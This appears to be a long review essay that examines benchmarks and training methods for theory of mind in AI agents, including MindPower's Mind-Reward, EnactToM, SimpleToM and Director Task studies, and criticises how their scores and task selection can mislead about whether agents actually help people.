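| Prompt | AC | Change in decision similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Six layers | 2.91 | – |
| Decision and action only | 0.82 | −1.24 points |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 0.90 | −4.89 points |

The differences in AC are large as ratios but amount to only two or three fully matched scenes out of 118. Decision similarity dropped most with the ordinary reasoning prompt, which has no solved example to imitate.

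### Training a model with Mind-Reward

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open VLM with about seven billion parameters, in two stages on 472 scenes, four-fifths of the total. The model received 32 frames from each video.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the annotators' answers in five passes through the training scenes. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which ran for 400 iterations:

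1. The model writes eight answers to the same scene.
2. A program gives each answer a reward.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

4. Answers with a positive Aᵢ become more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. Limits on how far the model can change keep one good or bad group from altering it too much.

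The reward has two parts. The first gives an answer one point if all six layers appear in the right order and zero otherwise. The second, Mind-Reward, measures how well the answer's content matches the reference.

To calculate Mind-Reward, another language model, Qwen3-Max, converts both answers into short symbolic statements. Written in roughly this notation, the main points of the apple scene would be:

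- *attribute_belief(robot, human_believes(apple_on(table)))*
- *hold_true_belief(robot, apple_on(fridge))*
- *attribute_desire(robot, assist(human, find(apple)))*
- *form_intention(robot, fetch(apple, from=fridge, to=Alice))*

Each statement records whose action or mental state it describes. If a model mixes up Alice's belief and its own, the first two statements no longer match the reference, but a text-similarity score might barely change. Zhang and colleagues could have used these statements to report how often each model got Alice's belief right, which would have been more informative about theory of mind than the similarity scores.

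Mind-Reward then applies three ROUGE measures to the lists of statements:

R_Mind = 0.2R₁ + 0.3R₂ + 0.5R_L

Mind-Reward uses the same measures and weights as SR, but applies them to all six layers instead of only the commands. The second stage therefore trains the model on nearly the same formula later used to grade its actions. This training should raise SR whether or not the model becomes more helpful.

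The reward also shares SR's weaknesses. Suppose that four answers to the apple scene have identical reasoning but different commands. One follows the reference, one brings milk, one walks to Alice and does nothing else, and one walks to her and tells her where the apple is. The average SR of the commands alone is about 53. Bringing milk scores above average at 62.5 and telling her scores below it at 23, so training would make the agent more likely to bring milk and less likely to tell Alice where the apple is.

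Half the weight goes to R_L, which depends on order. Order matters for commands, because the agent must open the fridge before taking anything out, but it matters much less for beliefs. A model that states where the apple is and then what Alice thinks would get a lower reward than one that states them in the reverse order, even though the content is the same.

#### What each stage added

| Training | SR | AC | Belief text | Judge (out of 10) |
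|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.15 | 29.21 | 6.72 |
| Mind-Reward only | 0.28 | 0.40 | 27.81 | 6.63 |
| Supervised only | 8.50 | 10.48 | 42.48 | 8.78 |
| Supervised, then Mind-Reward | 11.75 | 15.40 | 46.49 | 8.87 |

About 70% of the improvement in SR and AC came from the supervised stage. Reinforcement learning alone produced almost no improvement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model needs supervised training first, which makes sense because GRPO can only strengthen answers that the model already produces sometimes. If none of the eight answers resembles the reference, they all score about the same.

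After supervised training, Mind-Reward raised AC by nearly five points but the judge's score by only 0.09 out of 10. The judge has its own problems, and a score of 8.78 leaves little room to improve, but it is the only one of these measures that assesses whether the plan would help. Belief similarity rose by four points, so the gain isn't confined to the commands. These results don't show that Mind-Reward's particular design matters. To test that, Zhang and colleagues could have compared it with a simpler reward, such as one point for naming the right object and its location, or with more supervised training.

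#### The headline gains

The abstract reports that the trained model beats GPT-4o "by 12.77% in decision making and 12.49% in action generation". A reader might take this to mean that the trained model makes the right decision in 12.77% more scenes. Both figures are differences in points from the results table:

- Decision: 47.12 − 34.35 = 12.77 points of Sentence Transformer similarity.
- Action: 15.40 − 2.91 = 12.49 points of AC.

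The first means the model's sentences are closer to the annotators', and the second means more of its commands match theirs. Neither measures how many people the model helped.

The comparison also favours the trained model because the test scenes are a random fifth of the collection that supplied its training scenes. It had learned from 472 answers by the same annotators, about the same homes and in the same vocabulary, while GPT-4o had a prompt with two solved examples. Some of the gap must come from this familiarity. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the same 472 answers, or at least giving it the full list of commands and several dozen examples, would show how much of the gap does.

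Random splits cause a deeper problem when the scenes share a plot, because the same shortcut works in both parts of the split. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found theory-of-mind tasks on which a model could reach up to 99% accuracy by exploiting misleading regularities in the data. Questions about beliefs were especially prone to this, because a model can often answer them just by tracking where things are. They are more hopeful about reinforcement learning on data without such shortcuts. By contrast, *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that small language models learned the theory-of-mind tests they trained on but didn't gain a skill that carried over to others.

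Neither study examined MindPower, and its trained model is far from perfect even on familiar kinds of scene. To find out what it learned, researchers could train it on scenes from VirtualHome and test it on ThreeDWorld, or leave one story template out of training. Adding true-belief controls would be better still, because a model that just fetches whatever moved last would fail them.

### Scoring what happens to the person

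A fairer way to score a plan is to carry it out, as in MindHelper, where Zhang and colleagues watch videos of the results to decide whether each task succeeded. They also report SR and AC, so it is possible to compare the two approaches:

| System | Tasks completed | SR | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindClaw | 14.36% | 4.12 | 5.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.80% | 2.83 | 3.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.25% | 0 | 0 |
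| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0% | 0.47 | 0.68 |

MindClaw's AC is only 5.88, but it would be at least 14.36 if all its successful plans had contained every reference action. If both figures are averages over the same episodes, the successful plans contained at most 41% of the reference actions on average. AC therefore gave no credit for most of what the agent did to complete these tasks. It errs in the opposite direction for Qwen3-VL-30B, giving credit for a few matching actions even though the model completed no tasks.

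Matching also understates the gap between systems. MindClaw's AC is less than twice GPT-5.4's, but it completed nearly four times as many tasks.

Watching videos takes time, and two people might disagree about whether an agent has helped. Luo and colleagues automate part of the work in RoboBench by having a language model simulate carrying out the plan. Half of the score is the share of reference actions that appear in the plan, which is the same fraction as AC apart from rounding. For the other half, the model starts from a picture of the scene, goes through the plan and checks whether each step is possible. It then counts how many of the required changes take place, such as a drawer being open or an apple being on a plate. The annotators also record which steps depend on which, so a plan doesn't lose points for a harmless change of order.

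The resulting scores correlated with people's judgments at 0.83, compared with 0.73 for a language model that rated plans on general criteria such as rationality. The part of the score that counts matching actions also stayed consistent when Luo and colleagues tried four judge models and three prompts, whereas MindPower's judge score comes from one model and one prompt.

In the apple scene, the required changes might be that the fridge is open, the agent is holding the apple, and the apple is next to Alice. An agent that brings milk achieves only the first. With RoboBench's rounding, it gets 7 out of 10 for its actions and 3 out of 10 for the changes, or 50% overall, which is lower than its SR of 62.5 but still generous. An agent that tells Alice where the apple is gets 2 out of 10 for its actions and nothing for the changes, or 10% overall. Carrying out the plan doesn't help this agent,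 because the required changes are all to objects, whereas it has changed what Alice believes.

Another remedy is to accept more than one reference. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners* (2025) describes a method that picks the reference plan most similar in structure to each plan a model writes. It also measures how much of the plan the agent could execute. For the apple scene, annotators could write separate references for fetching the apple, telling Alice where it is and showing her. The agent that speaks would then get full marks, and so would the agent that closes the fridge and hands over the apple, if the annotators also wrote a fetching reference with those two steps. But the agent that brings milk would still match three of the four commands for fetching, so extra references fix only the scores that are too low.

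A test could fix both problems by running the plan and then checking where the apple is and what Alice believes. Bringing milk would fail both checks. Telling Alice where the apple is would pass the belief check immediately and the location check once she had fetched the apple. The simulated Alice would have to respond to what the agent says, walking to the fridge if she believes it and continuing to search if she doesn't.

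## Saying what a person believes versus acting on it

Asking a model where Alice thinks the apple is takes far less work than running a scene to the end and checking what happened to her. The question could replace the scene if models that answer it correctly also help her. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether they do by pairing questions about beliefs with tasks that depend on those beliefs. In some tests, models answer much better than they act, but in others the gap is small or reversed.

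### Whom to tell

In *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023) converted about 500 ToMi stories into a task called Thinking for Doing. In one story, Owen leaves before Nathan moves a suit from a cupboard to a basket. The original ToMi question is where Owen will look for the suit. In the converted version, both characters plan to use the suit soon, and the model must choose whom it would help most by saying where the suit is. The answer is Owen, since Nathan moved the suit himself.

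| | Where will the character look? | Whom should you tell? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93% | 50% |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 87% | 30% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 87% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 15% |
| People | 100% | 90% |
| Guessing | 50% | 26% |

The intended answers were clear to people. Twenty raters without special training judged about 80 of the stories, and at least 17 agreed on each one.

Telling the models that Owen would look in the cupboard helped them a lot. So did telling them only that the useful information was about an item's location, which reveals nothing about anyone's belief. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models could often make the necessary inference but didn't identify it as the one that mattered. GPT-4's score rose from 50% to 71% with a prompt that had it predict what might happen next and then consider which action would help.

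The task is still a multiple-choice question about a text. A model can also pass by choosing whichever character didn't see the suit being moved, without considering where that character thinks it is.

### Predicting and judging what people do

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,147 two-sentence stories about more ordinary situations. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models answer three questions: whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable.

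| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |

Guessing would score 50% on each question. When Gu and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about awareness in the prompt, its behaviour score rose to 96.9% and its judgment score to 84.1%. GPT-4o's scores also rose, to 82.8% and 42.2%. Telling the models to think step by step helped less.

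The awareness scores probably overstate what the models understand. The main character never knows the hidden fact, so "no" is always the right answer. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models tested, scored 91.8%, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%. A habit of answering "no" would explain the smaller model's higher score better than a better understanding of awareness would. Adding stories in which the main character knows the fact, such as one where Mary has seen the mould, would test which explanation is right.

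Some judgment scores are so far below 50% that the models can't have been guessing. They presumably judged Mary's purchase by the state of the chips instead of by what she knew.

Predicting behaviour still counts as literal theory of mind under the definition Riemer and colleagues use. SimpleToM therefore compares different kinds of answers about other people and doesn't test whether a model helps them. Its results still matter for a household agent that has to predict where Alice will walk.

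Newer models do very well on the classic question. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned almost 100% probability to the container where a mistaken character should look. GPT-4o assigned it between 43% and about 77%, depending on the version of the story. GPT-5's success didn't carry over even to SimpleToM, another written test, where it predicted behaviour correctly in only 64.4% of the stories.

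*Agentic Large Language Models* lists three possible reasons for such gaps. A model may lack the ability, have it but not use it without prompting, or represent the belief in a way that doesn't affect its choice of action. The survey favours the second explanation because prompts that guide a model's reasoning improve its results. It suggests that models may use their ability to reason about beliefs only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem. If so, a household agent may not use it when a woman simply walks into a kitchen.

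### Household teams with private knowledge

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures AI agents' answers and actions on the same household tasks. It has 300 tasks set in simulated 3D homes, mostly for teams of three agents. Each agent has private information, can't enter certain rooms, and can send only a few messages. In more than half of the tasks, each agent can message only certain partners.

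The goals specify both how the home should end up and who must know about it. For example:

on(bowl, table) ∧ K₀(K₁(on(bowl, table)))

K₁ means "agent 1 knows that". Agent 1 counts as knowing a fact if it saw the fact or received a message about it. The formula requires the bowl to be on the table and agent 0 to know that agent 1 knows this. Only the physical part counts towards completing the task. The knowledge part becomes questions that each agent answers after the episode, such as what another agent would report about a cabinet.

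Before accepting a task, Juneja and colleagues use a planning program to confirm that some sequence of actions and messages achieves the whole goal. They also run the task after revealing all private information to every agent, and reject it if the agents still fail. Without this second check, 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable even with full information. The check makes it less likely that a later failure comes from trouble with navigation or handling objects.

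Seven models attempted each task three times. The table gives the average success rate for a single attempt:

| Model | Standard split: acted | Standard split: answered | Hard split: acted | Hard split: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
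| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| Average | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

On the hard split, models did much better at answering questions about a person's belief than at acting on it, by either of two measures. Averaged over single runs, they scored 45.0% on belief answers and 5.2% on actions. When all three runs had to be right, belief answers averaged 16.4%, and no model completed any task. The abstract pairs the 45.0% for answers with the zero for actions, although these figures come from different measures.

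#### Why the hard split may exaggerate the gap

On the standard split, the models were on average almost equally good at saying what a person believes and acting on it. Both Gemini models were better at acting, while o3 and GPT-5.4-mini were better at answering.

How the tasks were chosen probably explains some of the difference between the splits. An AI system writes new tasks after seeing examples of old ones. Certain models had failed 80% of these examples for the standard split and 90% for the hard split. The researchers also normally keep a task only if the target model fails it under ordinary conditions and succeeds with full information.

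Both steps select tasks on which models fail to act, regardless of whether they answer questions about beliefs correctly. This would make models look worse at acting than at answering even if they were equally good at both. Similarly, if a school compared the maths and history marks of pupils who had just failed maths, history would look like their stronger subject.

Failures by GPT-5.4, a Claude Sonnet model and DeepSeek-v3.2 guided the task writing. The Gemini models weren't used this way, which may have helped them on the standard split, but they too did badly on the hard split.

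The average score for belief answers more than doubled on the hard split, which selection doesn't explain. The questions there may be easier. If so, the two splits differ in what they ask as well as in how hard it is to act.

#### How many tasks the models attempted

Juneja and colleagues state that each split contains 150 tasks, but the printed error margins imply that the models attempted only about 40 from each. The margins are standard errors, which for a success rate *p* over *n* attempts are:

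standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Gemini-Pro's rate of 39.2% on the standard split has a margin of 4.5 points, so:

n = 0.392 · 0.608 / 0.045² ≈ 118

This is close to 120, or 40 tasks attempted three times each. With 150 tasks, the margin would be about 2.3 points. The scores that combine all three runs also change in steps of 2.5 points, or one task in 40. The results table refers to "matched" subsets, so the researchers may have run a sample from each split. With 40 tasks, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

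#### A location named too late

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failed attempts by hand and attributed 37 to problems with sharing or using knowledge. In seven, an agent held back a fact until a partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent completed a physical step but never made sure that the partner who needed to know about it had found out. In four, agents wasted scarce messages. The rest involved private goals or requests that a partner couldn't carry out.

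In one of the seven, a picture frame has to go on cabinet 43 in the kitchen. Agent 0 knows this but can't enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows the frame is in a closet that it can't enter. Agent 2 can fetch the frame but doesn't know where it is or where it has to go.

1. In the first four turns, agent 0 looks for objects and sends no messages.
2. On turn 5, agent 1 tells agent 2 to put the frame on cabinet 40, which is a guess.
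3. On turn 10, agent 2 puts it there.
4. On turn 16, agent 0 asks agent 2 to move it to cabinet 43, but the episode is about to end.

Juneja and colleagues conclude that agent 0 failed to consider that agent 1 would guess. This is plausible, but as with the silent models in MindHelper, we can't tell from the agent's silence what it knew. It may never have noticed that its partners didn't know the location, or it may have noticed and carried on with its own work. Only in the second case would it have failed to act on a belief about its partners.

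The belief questions can't distinguish these possibilities, because the agents answer them at the end. By then an agent has seen and heard more, so a correct answer doesn't show that it had the belief when it needed it. A better test would pause a copy of the episode at turn 4, ask agent 0 whether its partners know the location, and let the original continue without the question.

Some of the eight cases of missing confirmation are also hard to interpret. In the example given, an agent opens a fridge and never tells the others. But the fridge is open, as the goal requires, and whether the others know doesn't count towards completing the task, so something else must have caused the task to fail.

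EnactToM gives only indirect evidence about how well an agent would help Alice. The partners in its tasks are AI agents, and they mostly lack information rather than hold a false belief. One agent's mistake can also make the whole team fail, so the scores don't measure how well one agent would help one person. Unlike the agents, Alice has no message limit, and she could ask a question or open the fridge herself.

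### When asking about a belief changes the action

EnactToM's belief questions come after the agents have finished acting, so the answers can't influence what they do. Many other tests put a question about the person's perspective and then one about the action in the same prompt. If the model describes the perspective correctly but gets the action wrong, researchers tend to conclude that it failed to use what it knew. That conclusion assumes the model would have acted the same way without the first question.

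The Director Task shows why it is risky to assume that an agent that can say what a person believes will also use that knowledge when it acts. In the version for people, a director asks a participant to move objects on a grid, some of which only the participant can see. If the director asks for "the small candle" and the smallest candle is hidden from the director, the participant should move the smallest one that both can see, but adults sometimes reach for the hidden one.

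In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave nine VLMs 12 scenes of this kind with coloured blocks. The models correctly reported which blocks the director could see 71.3% of the time but chose the right block only 12.0% of the time. Gemini 3.0 Pro made almost all of the correct choices, getting all 12 right, while seven models got none. When the prompt first asked what the director could see, the models chose the right block 59.3% of the time.

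The same question had the opposite effect in the partition test by Guo and colleagues. It made most models more likely to choose the largest block, which the director couldn't see. GPT-5.6 Terra chose that block in 3.6% of replies without the question and 91.9% with it. Grok 4.6 and the open model Muse Glimmer-30B showed no detectable increase.

Several variations help to explain what happened:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
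|---|---|
| Ask how many blocks are on the table instead of what the director can see | Choices of the hidden block rise by at most 5.4 points on the five GPT models tested |
| Ask which block the director *means*, not which one the model will move | Asking what the director can see adds at most 3.6 points on three GPT models |
| Ask which block the director *wants* the model to move | Choices of the hidden block fall by 12 to 76 points on six GPT models |

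Guo and colleagues suggest that the first question changes how the model interprets the second. Survey researchers have seen something similar in people. When an interviewer introduces questions about someone's relationship and their life as a whole together, people answer the second as if it excluded the relationship. After a question about the director's view, a model may likewise take "Which number will you move?" to be about its own view. The written reasoning of Qwen3.8-27B fits this account. It picked the largest block in its own view in 39% of cases when the first question was included and 12% when it wasn't.

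The two studies differ in their scenes, labels and wording, and Guo and colleagues can't tell which of these reversed the effect. In either case, a correct report followed by a wrong action doesn't show that the model failed to use the person's perspective. To show that, researchers would need to test the same action without asking the question first.

The version without the question is also closer to a real kitchen, where nobody asks the agent what Alice can see before it acts. In that version, five of the six GPT models chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies, so they could take another person's view into account without a reminder, at least in a simple picture.

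MindPower's six-layer format raises the same problem, because the model writes down Alice's belief before choosing an action. The prompt that asks only for a decision and an action provides a baseline, but Zhang and colleagues ran it only on GPT-4o. Moving the belief question to the end of the six-layer prompt would not help, because a model reads the whole prompt before replying. When Guo and colleagues tried this on three GPT models, choices of the hidden block still rose by 19 to 63 points. The experimenter should ask about the belief only after the model has committed to an action.

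### Acting to change what someone believes

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reversed the usual test by giving a model a belief to bring about in a character. The model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but it couldn't tell them anything. To make Sally wrongly think that a marble was in the basket, for example, it would let her see the marble there, send her out and then move the marble.

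The 600 tasks took place in five settings, such as a hotel and a hospital. Some required characters to end up with true beliefs and others with false ones, including beliefs about what another character believes. Each task also had a quiz version, with a story in which the target beliefs come about and a question on each part of the goal. A model had to answer every question correctly to pass, just as it had to achieve every part of the goal when acting.

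The results for the 440 false-belief tasks make it possible to check how well the quiz predicts action. The last two columns divide the tasks by whether the model passed the quiz version:

| Model | Passed the quiz | Succeeded at acting | Acting success where it passed the quiz | Acting success where it failed the quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 82% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 52% | 31% |
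| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 38% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 36% | 23% |

The quiz would have been a poor way to choose among these four models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest quiz score and the lowest acting score, and GPT-5 had the reverse. The quiz did identify much weaker models, since two older Claude Haiku models passed it no more than 10% of the time and almost never succeeded at acting.

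Passing the quiz version of a task raised a model's chance of completing that task only slightly, by nine points for GPT-5. Slater and colleagues suggest that models trained to work as agents may handle a problem better when it calls for actions. GPT-5 also had one of the wide gaps in SimpleToM, so the same model can show a large gap on one test and none on another.

Forty people also attempted the tasks, using a drag-and-drop screen. GPT-5 was the only model to outperform them, although its success varied more between settings than theirs. The people had first passed two simple practice tasks, and the models worked in text, so the comparison is approximate.

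Every model, like the people, did better when the goal was a true belief. This is encouraging for false-belief correction, which has the same goal. For example, an agent could show Alice where the apple is by waiting until she is in the kitchen and then opening the fridge in front of her.

But the test gives the model much of what a household agent would have to work out. The model receives the exact belief to produce, and the characters always go where it sends them. The model doesn't have to notice that anyone is mistaken or decide whether that person would want to know.
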